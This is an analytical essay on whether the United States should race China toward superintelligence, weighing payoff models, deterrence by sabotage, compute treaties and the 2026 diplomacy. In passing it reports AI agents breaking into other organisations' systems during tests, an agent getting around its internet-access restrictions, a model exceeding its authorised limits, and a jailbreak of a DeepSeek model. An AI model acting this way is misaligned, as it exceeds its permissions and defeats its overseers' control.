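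The closest model for countries is in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Two states each choose either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. If loss of control is bad enough compared with defeat, both prefer to pause whatever the other does. If the states are nearly level and fear defeat more, both race. Between these extremes, in some cases each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause too. In others, the leader pauses because it has more to lose, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to catch up. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. However, the paper's conclusions follow from its assumptions.

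*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. It treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure relative to its opponent, so both cut safety to the minimum. This result follows almost automatically from defining security as being stronger than the other side. A government that also considered the risk of losing control of its own AI might choose differently.

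*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players took more risks when they fell behind, and that their risk-taking also depended on their opponent's behaviour and how the first round had gone. This fits the worry that a country trailing in a race will gamble, but it is limited evidence. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and a reckless player endangered only themselves.

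### When racing pays

A government deciding whether to race could use a simpler calculation. As before, American control scores 1, Chinese control *v* and loss of control 0. If *q* is the chance that America wins the race and *s* is the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI, the expected value is *s*(*q* + (1 − *q*)*v*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises the American chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers safety from 0.8 to 0.7. The chances of each outcome are then:

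| | American control | Chinese control | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without racing | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Racing | 56% | 14% | 30% |

If a future controlled from Washington has a value of 1 and one controlled from Beijing has a value of *v*, the expected value is 0.48 + 0.32*v* without racing and 0.56 + 0.14*v* with it. Racing is better only if *v* is below 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. So racing is better if the future controlled from Beijing would be a third as good as the one controlled from Washington, but not if it would be half as good.

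By the same calculation, if *v* is 0.8, racing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of losing control from 20% to no more than about 23%. If *v* is 0, the limit is 40%.

For people who think a permanent police state would be worse than extinction, *v* is negative. At −1, the expected value is 0.16 without racing and 0.42 with it, and racing would still be worthwhile with a 73% chance of losing control. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about this way of thinking from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials will "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. If *v* is negative enough, those officials would be reasoning correctly. But if *v* is below −4, even racing has a negative expected value. It would then be better to make sure that nobody controlled the AI, and anyone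 who finds that conclusion absurd does not really put *v* that low.

The calculation so far assumes that both countries are equally careful. If China instead has only a 50% chance of controlling its AI, whatever the United States does, racing raises the overall chance of losing control only from 32% to 34%, because it makes the more reckless side less likely to win. Racing is then the better choice whenever *v* is below 0.8. This is probably the best safety argument for racing, but it works only if *v* is positive. For someone who would rather see humanity extinct than ruled by the Party, *v* is negative, and the risk that the Party's AI escapes makes a Chinese victory less bad.

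The argument also depends on China not reacting. If an American sprint made China sprint too, the American chance of winning might rise only to 65%, and China's chance of keeping control might fall from 50% to 30%. The chance of losing control would then be 44%, and racing would be worthwhile only if *v* were below about −0.26. In these examples, China's reaction matters more than most plausible disagreements about how bad Chinese rule would be.

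Mateusz quotes a more extreme view, that this would be a "suicide race" in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. On that view, *s* in the calculation is close to zero however carefully anyone proceeds, so every option is worth almost nothing and it makes little difference who is ahead.

### Two papers against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not even in the interest of the likely winner. They start from the payoffs they think advocates of racing have in mind and adjust them in three steps. This table shows the payoffs for one country.

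| | Advocates' view | After two adjustments | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. The second lowers the payoff when both countries race, because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Even so, a country never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Only the final step, which adds the benefits of cooperation and perhaps deterrence, makes holding back the better choice, and only if the rival is likely to hold back too. According to the paper, only the order of the numbers matters. Taken literally, the numbers in the final step favor holding back if the chance that the rival will do the same is more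 than one in three.

The case against racing therefore depends heavily on whether the other side can be persuaded not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to do so. They add in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff when both countries race could fall below 0, in which case a country should hold back whatever its rival does. This corresponds to a high *v* in the earlier calculation.

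Their most original argument is that racing makes existing safety research less useful, as well as leaving less time for new research. Much of this research tests whether a model is dangerous, for example whether it deceives its makers. The results are of little use to a company that can't stop and would release the model anyway.

They also point out that alignment would deal with only one of the catastrophes they fear. An obedient AI could still help someone seize power, and its success could still provoke an attack by a rival. Governments need laws and agreements to prevent these outcomes, and those take time to negotiate however clever the AI becomes.

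Rendall and colleagues put more emphasis on war. Each side might misjudge how strong AI had made the other, or attack because it expected to be defenceless soon. They think officials may be slow to take superintelligence seriously, which would make an early attack less likely. If racing still added a 5% chance of a nuclear war as bad as losing control, racing in the first example would be worthwhile only if *v* were below about 0.28, down from 0.44.

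They recommend that the United States share its safety research with China even if it gets nothing in return. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. But a method that keeps an AI obedient would also help the Party build the loyal police and army that people fear. Only someone who thinks Chinese control is better than loss of control would consider sharing it clearly good. Methods for detecting a dangerous model are less of a problem, because they could give the Party a reason to stop without making its AI more obedient.

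### Whether a lead buys time for safety

The 2013 model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's answer that a long lead would let the United States slow down later. With an enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.6. But the model assigns leads by luck, so it leaves out what a real country would have to do to get one.

Suppose the United States would build a dangerous AI in 36 months and China in 40. If the United States speeds up by four months, its lead grows from four months to eight, and it can pause for eight months at the end. But China will still get there in 40 months, so the speedup only moves four months of caution from the beginning to the end, without adding any time. If copying American models also speeds China up by two months, the total time falls from 40 months to 38.

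Moving the caution to the end could still be an improvement, because researchers would have far more capable AI to study and could use it to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this argument, but reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI. They would learn less before the final pause, when a mistake would matter most.

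The United States could also lengthen its lead by slowing China down. If chip controls delayed China from month 40 to month 44, the lead would grow to eight months at no loss to American researchers. The argument that a lead improves safety therefore supports export controls more than it supports speeding up American development. But controls may make China more afraid of losing. In the 2013 model, if controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled the runner-up's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38.

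Gan's model gives a rough idea of what a pause might achieve. A year's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a target Gan took from the AI Futures Project scenario. On the same assumptions, a four-month pause would cut it only to about 63%. With a lead of three to eight months, the United States could use its whole lead to pause and still face most of the danger.

The leader also has to be willing to use its lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would, since the Trump administration has talked about global dominance in AI but shown little concern about alignment. They also doubt that China would wait for the United States to finish that work rather than attack.

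### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, several American companies slowed down. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, the testing organisation METR reported in August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

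OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as saying it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

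These decisions are evidence against the most pessimistic models. OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly tied, and in the 2013 model a leader with almost no lead takes almost no precautions. One explanation is that enmity between the companies is low, meaning that neither would consider the other's success a catastrophe. Another is that nobody thought a few weeks would decide who ruled the world. Both companies also had ordinary reasons to stop, such as lawsuits and investigations, which might not restrain a secret government project.

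The pauses are weaker evidence that a leader would use a long lead for safety work. Most of them followed break-ins, and the August ones lasted weeks, when even two weeks is only about a ninth of a four-month lead. The shelved release is more encouraging, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before customers had the model, but a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it for research. Other companies also kept going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same week as OpenAI's September pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 the week after, according to Reuters and the website 9to5Google. Gan would expect roughly this result when one company slows down alone.

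When Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge in February, it said it would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. This written policy supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead makes caution possible. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American. Under its policy, Anthropic would not pause for lack of safeguards while another American company was level with it, however far the United States was ahead of China.

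## What governments can do and what they have agreed

A government that fears a permanent Chinese police state has options other than racing as fast as possible. It could win first and then bargain with China, hold a lead and use the extra time to work on safety, threaten to sabotage anyone who makes a bid for dominance, or agree with China that both will slow down. These options rely on different parts of the argument, so someone who rejects one of the six claims may still have a good reason to support at least one option.

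### Win first, then bargain

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, keep the best ones from its adversaries and build powerful AI quickly. It would use the AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei thought a temporary lead might be enough for this to work.

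The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the coalition would win the race and then lose control of its AI. He would rather each country set binding safety standards for its own AI companies, as it does for drug makers. He argues that China would do this for its own sake, because the Party doesn't want a machine to overthrow it. Tegmark disputes the third claim, and his objection is much weaker if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

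Even if the AI obeys perfectly, a coalition with an overwhelming lead could break its promise to share, and China has to decide how to react before it knows whether that will happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would get 25 if the coalition kept its promise, 5 if it broke it, and 15 if China sprinted or turned to sabotage while it still could. With *p* as the chance that the coalition keeps its promise, China should wait only if 25*p* + 5(1 − *p*) is greater than 15, which means *p* must be above one half. The coalition would therefore need some way to bind itself before it had won, such as giving other countries a say in how its data centres are run.

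Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May while Trump was visiting Beijing, describes two possible futures. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the gap is growing. In the worse one, China is only a few months behind and adopts AI faster, including in its armed forces. To reach the better future, Anthropic wants the US government to stop the smuggling and foreign renting of chips, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. It supports safety talks with China but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

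Most of the 2026 estimates put the American lead at three to eight months. For a six-month lead in mid-2026 to grow to 18 months by the end of 2028, Chinese models would have to improve at only 60% of the American pace. Anthropic expects the shortage of chips to slow them down, citing an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with about a sixteenth of the computation, so a large deficit in chips may produce only a small American lead. Anthropic replies that Chinese companies have kept up by copying American models and using American chips that the controls should have kept from them. If that is right, the November rule on renting chips should widen the lead during 2027, provided the government enforces it.

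Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that DeepSeek does less to stop criminals from misusing its model, but little evidence of whether the company could keep control of a much more advanced one.

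ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's policy writing to religious dogma and accuses the company of asserting opinions with unfounded confidence. Anthropic is more cautious about the word "race", which it says gives a false impression that there is a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. If nobody can win conclusively, a Chinese lead would not be permanent either. Years of cheaper repression in China, and in countries that buy its systems, would still be very bad, but they would not justify the same risks as a permanent police state would.

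The strategy of winning and then bargaining relies on the first, third, fifth and sixth claims. It would be failing if China were still well under a year behind in 2028 despite strict controls, or if China responded to a growing American lead with a crash programme. It would also fail if the American government got its lead but kept finding reasons to put off the bargain.

### Hold a lead and spend it on safety

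Amodei put more emphasis on caution in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate too. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Coordinating the pace of AI development is harder. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's permission. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump had asked AI companies not to slow down because he feared the US would lose its dominance. Governments are also slow, as Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

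An American slowdown would give safety researchers more time, and let the United States keep its lead longer, if China relies partly on copying American models. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and cuts its pace by half. If China continues at full speed, it catches up after 12 months. American companies make six months' worth of progress in that time, so their safety researchers gain six months. But if China relies partly on copying, its pace will fall when there is less to copy. If it falls by a quarter, China takes 24 months to catch up and the researchers gain 12.

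This course depends much less on the fifth claim than the entente does, because someone who thinks a future controlled from Beijing would be tolerable can still want more time for safety. It assumes that the third claim is uncertain, that more research can make it true, and that the leading companies would rather use up their lead than extend it. The plan would be failing if a company kept training a model after the evaluators warned that it was dangerous, or if companies delayed their public releases but used the unreleased models to speed up their own research.

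### Threaten to sabotage a bid for dominance

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI that could dominate them. Because both sides know this, they reason, neither should try to build one. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

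The threatened state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as bribing an employee or corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, and finally bomb them. To keep such a conflict from spreading, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make clear in advance which actions would lead to which responses. They also want new data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

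Deterrence relies heavily on the first claim, since nobody would risk a war to stop a rival from having slightly better AI. It doesn't depend on the third or the fifth. A country could make the same threat whether it feared its rival would control a superintelligence or fail to control it.

The threat must also be believable. Suppose nuclear war would be ten times as bad for the attacker as domination by its rival, and a successful attack on the rival's project would end the danger. Attacking then makes sense only if the chance that the project would lead to domination if left alone is more than ten times the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war. If the chance of domination is 20%, the attacker can accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 2%. If it waits until the chance of domination is 80%, it can accept up to 8%, but by then the rival may have copied the model to other sites or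 put it to work on defence. A government that considered domination as bad as nuclear war could accept a risk of 20% even at the earlier point, so the fear of permanent tyranny makes the threat more believable and a catastrophic war more likely.

Estimating *p* is the hardest part. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. A breakthrough might also be a better training method run on chips that everyone already knew about. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised related doubts about whether sabotage could reliably stop a project, and whether a state would risk a major war when so much about the technology was uncertain. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without a precise red line. That is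 also true of nuclear deterrence, but governments can recognise a nuclear explosion more easily than an AI breakthrough.

Accidents add to the danger. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody at OpenAI had ordered an attack. If they had broken into Alibaba, Chinese officials might have concluded that the sabotage had begun.

Even successful deterrence only delays superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes an essay that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published on 22 November. He finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and doesn't think society should accept a "handover" to AI. Governments would still need to find a way to avoid a handover in the time that a threat of sabotage gives them.

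This course would be visibly failing if a country moved its training underground or spread it over so many sites that nobody could stop it. An actual attack would also be a failure, because the threat is meant to work without being carried out.

### Agree to slow down or stop

A treaty would aim to stop both countries from building superintelligence without anyone having to attack a data centre. Each would have to believe the other was complying. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, so most proposals start by controlling the chips.

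The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 66 times that many calculations and training Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times as many. The agreement would also put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under supervision.

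The two limits reinforce each other. A cluster of 16 H100s, just small enough to escape supervision, would do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at 40% of capacity and need about five years to reach 10²⁴. But if better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years the same cluster could train a model as capable as one banned today in under seven months. The treaty would therefore have to keep lowering its limits or restrict research into better methods. Inspectors can count chips, but they would find it much harder to detect such research.

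They would also need to know what the supervised chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit suggests a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind model. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The company would keep a detailed record of its training, and inspectors would rerun parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a secret run used 2% of a country's chips, checking 150 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in that run.

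This works only for chips that inspectors know about. In a little over six months, about 10,000 hidden H100s could do as much computation as GPT-5's training required. They would use roughly 14 megawatts, which a factory could plausibly need for other purposes, so it would be difficult to find them from their electricity use. The treaty therefore needs a reliable count of chips already sold. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 50,000 chips. If the charges are true, some buyers already know how to divert far more chips than a secret project would need.

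A treaty relies on less of the original argument than the other three courses do. Governments could want one because they fear losing control of AI or because they fear each other, and they wouldn't have to agree on which was worse. But a treaty would leave the Communist Party in power with all the surveillance it has now, so it would offer little to someone who mainly wants to free people in Xinjiang. It also needs political support that neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, which she says can't wait until 2027, but Trump opposes any global regulation that would hold the technology back.

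Missing chips would be the clearest sign of cheating. Inspectors should also worry if a government turned them away from a site, or if leading researchers stopped publishing and nobody could say where they worked. Suspicion might wreck the agreement even if both sides were obeying it, so good verification is as useful to a country that complies as it is to one that distrusts the other side.

### What China says it wants

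An agreement to slow AI development would need Beijing's consent. Xi set out China's position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It says AI should always remain under human control, and that every country has an equal right to develop it, whatever its size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups and barriers that keep other countries from the technology. In July 2025 the government added an Action Plan that covers testing and safety standards, data centres, energy and help for poorer countries, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. Neither document proposes slowing the development of more capable models.

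China has a reason to reject a slowdown whatever it thinks of the dangers. A freeze at today's level would leave it behind in models and with perhaps a tenth of American computing power. China would probably sign only a treaty that let it catch up, relaxed the chip controls, or gave it something else of similar value.

Chinese commentators describe American caution as a tactic. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected that more chip controls would make Chinese companies self-sufficient. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November rule on renting chips. It also quotes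 a Chinese scholar who wants Washington to undo the harm with "concrete steps".

Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile, but Anthropic cites executives at Chinese companies who call the shortage of computing power a chief obstacle. One said access to American chips would make a "really huge" difference. Anthropic suspects that the officials and state media are trying to influence American policy. That may be so, but the officials could also sincerely believe that the controls hurt now and will help China's chip industry later.

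Some Chinese experts take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. A safety framework that Chinese standards bodies issued in September 2025 lists it as a risk, and a think tank attached to the Ministry of State Security has called for a shared vocabulary of risk. The two governments need one, since they currently can't agree on whether to call the technology AI.

### Geneva, Lima and the alarm over Mythos

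American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology industry. Washington had sent technology officials to discuss risks and did not intend to negotiate over chips. Beijing's delegation came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and regarded the chip controls as part of the problem. The two governments held no second round while Biden was president.

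When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement, which both governments published, includes no inspections and would be hard to verify. But neither side gave up much by making it, since no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine.

The subject became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had suddenly mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

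Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's CISS, says he and Xi agreed there to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The alarm over Mythos may have encouraged them, though the timing alone can't show that it did. According to Fudan University (2026), the visit made the discussion of AI more pragmatic. American specialists and others in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

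In September, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said his counterpart on AI was He Lifeng, the vice-premier who also handles trade (IANS, *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails*). He Lifeng has much more authority than the diplomats who went to Geneva. But because the same two men handle both trade and AI, either government could easily make cooperation on safety depend on tariffs or chips.

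### What both governments have published

At the September summit, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical except that they use different names for the technology. Other reported agreements appear in only one side's account, or the two sides describe them differently.

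| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Published, with the next exchange "by November 2026" | Published, with the next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Published | Published |
| The term "super intelligence" | The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it | The foreign ministry "respects the US side's wording" |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent described it in a television interview | Xi called for AI always to remain under human control |
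| Regulation | Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" | Xi called for more coordination against safety risks |

The American and Chinese governments have given such different accounts of a new term that an unwritten agreement between them about weapons deserves some scepticism. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed on the term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. In Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry says only that it attaches importance to the American position.

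The incident channel could be valuable, particularly if an AI broke into a system in the other country and looked like a weapon. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that each country would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

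A channel helps only if both governments use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government might also hesitate to report its own accident, because its rival would learn what the AI could do and how badly the government had lost control of it. The two countries could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a short list of events they must report, such as a model copying itself to outside computers.

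### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Trump told reporters that the two countries would have some "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

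The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. In the version Global Times carried, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese statement also promised more cooperation on AI. None of this contradicts Bessent, but it doesn't commit the Chinese army to anything specific.

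TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be checked. The two governments would have to decide which actions count as major and what a person has to do to be "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved, but may only be accepting the machine's output. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. The United States has similar ambitions. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

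The 2024 nuclear agreement is easier to keep because a decision to use nuclear weapons would be rare and unmistakable. A war with thousands of drones would involve far more decisions, many of them needed too quickly for people to make. The Shenzhen agreement might therefore restrain the start of a war better than the fighting that followed.

It also has little to do with police states. An agreement to keep soldiers in command of military AI would preserve one protection against tyranny, but only if the people involved could refuse orders. None of the agreements limits what either government may do with AI to its own citizens.

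Neither leader treated the summit as an end to the competition. Trump rejected global rules for AI there, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said American companies must stay ahead as the best defence against them. It is unclear whether AI specialists from the two countries held the separate exchange that both governments had promised for November.

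The presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (Interfax, 2026) reports that Trump said in early December that Xi would come. The summit itself may produce little, since the United States had cut back its agenda by July (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). Trade is likely to take up much of the presidents' time. *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (Sky News Arabia, 2026) describes a new quarrel over Chinese business regulations and says the trade truce expires on 10 January. If the presidents do discuss AI, they could most easily make progress on the incident channel, because both governments have agreed in writing to have one and still need to say who will answer it.
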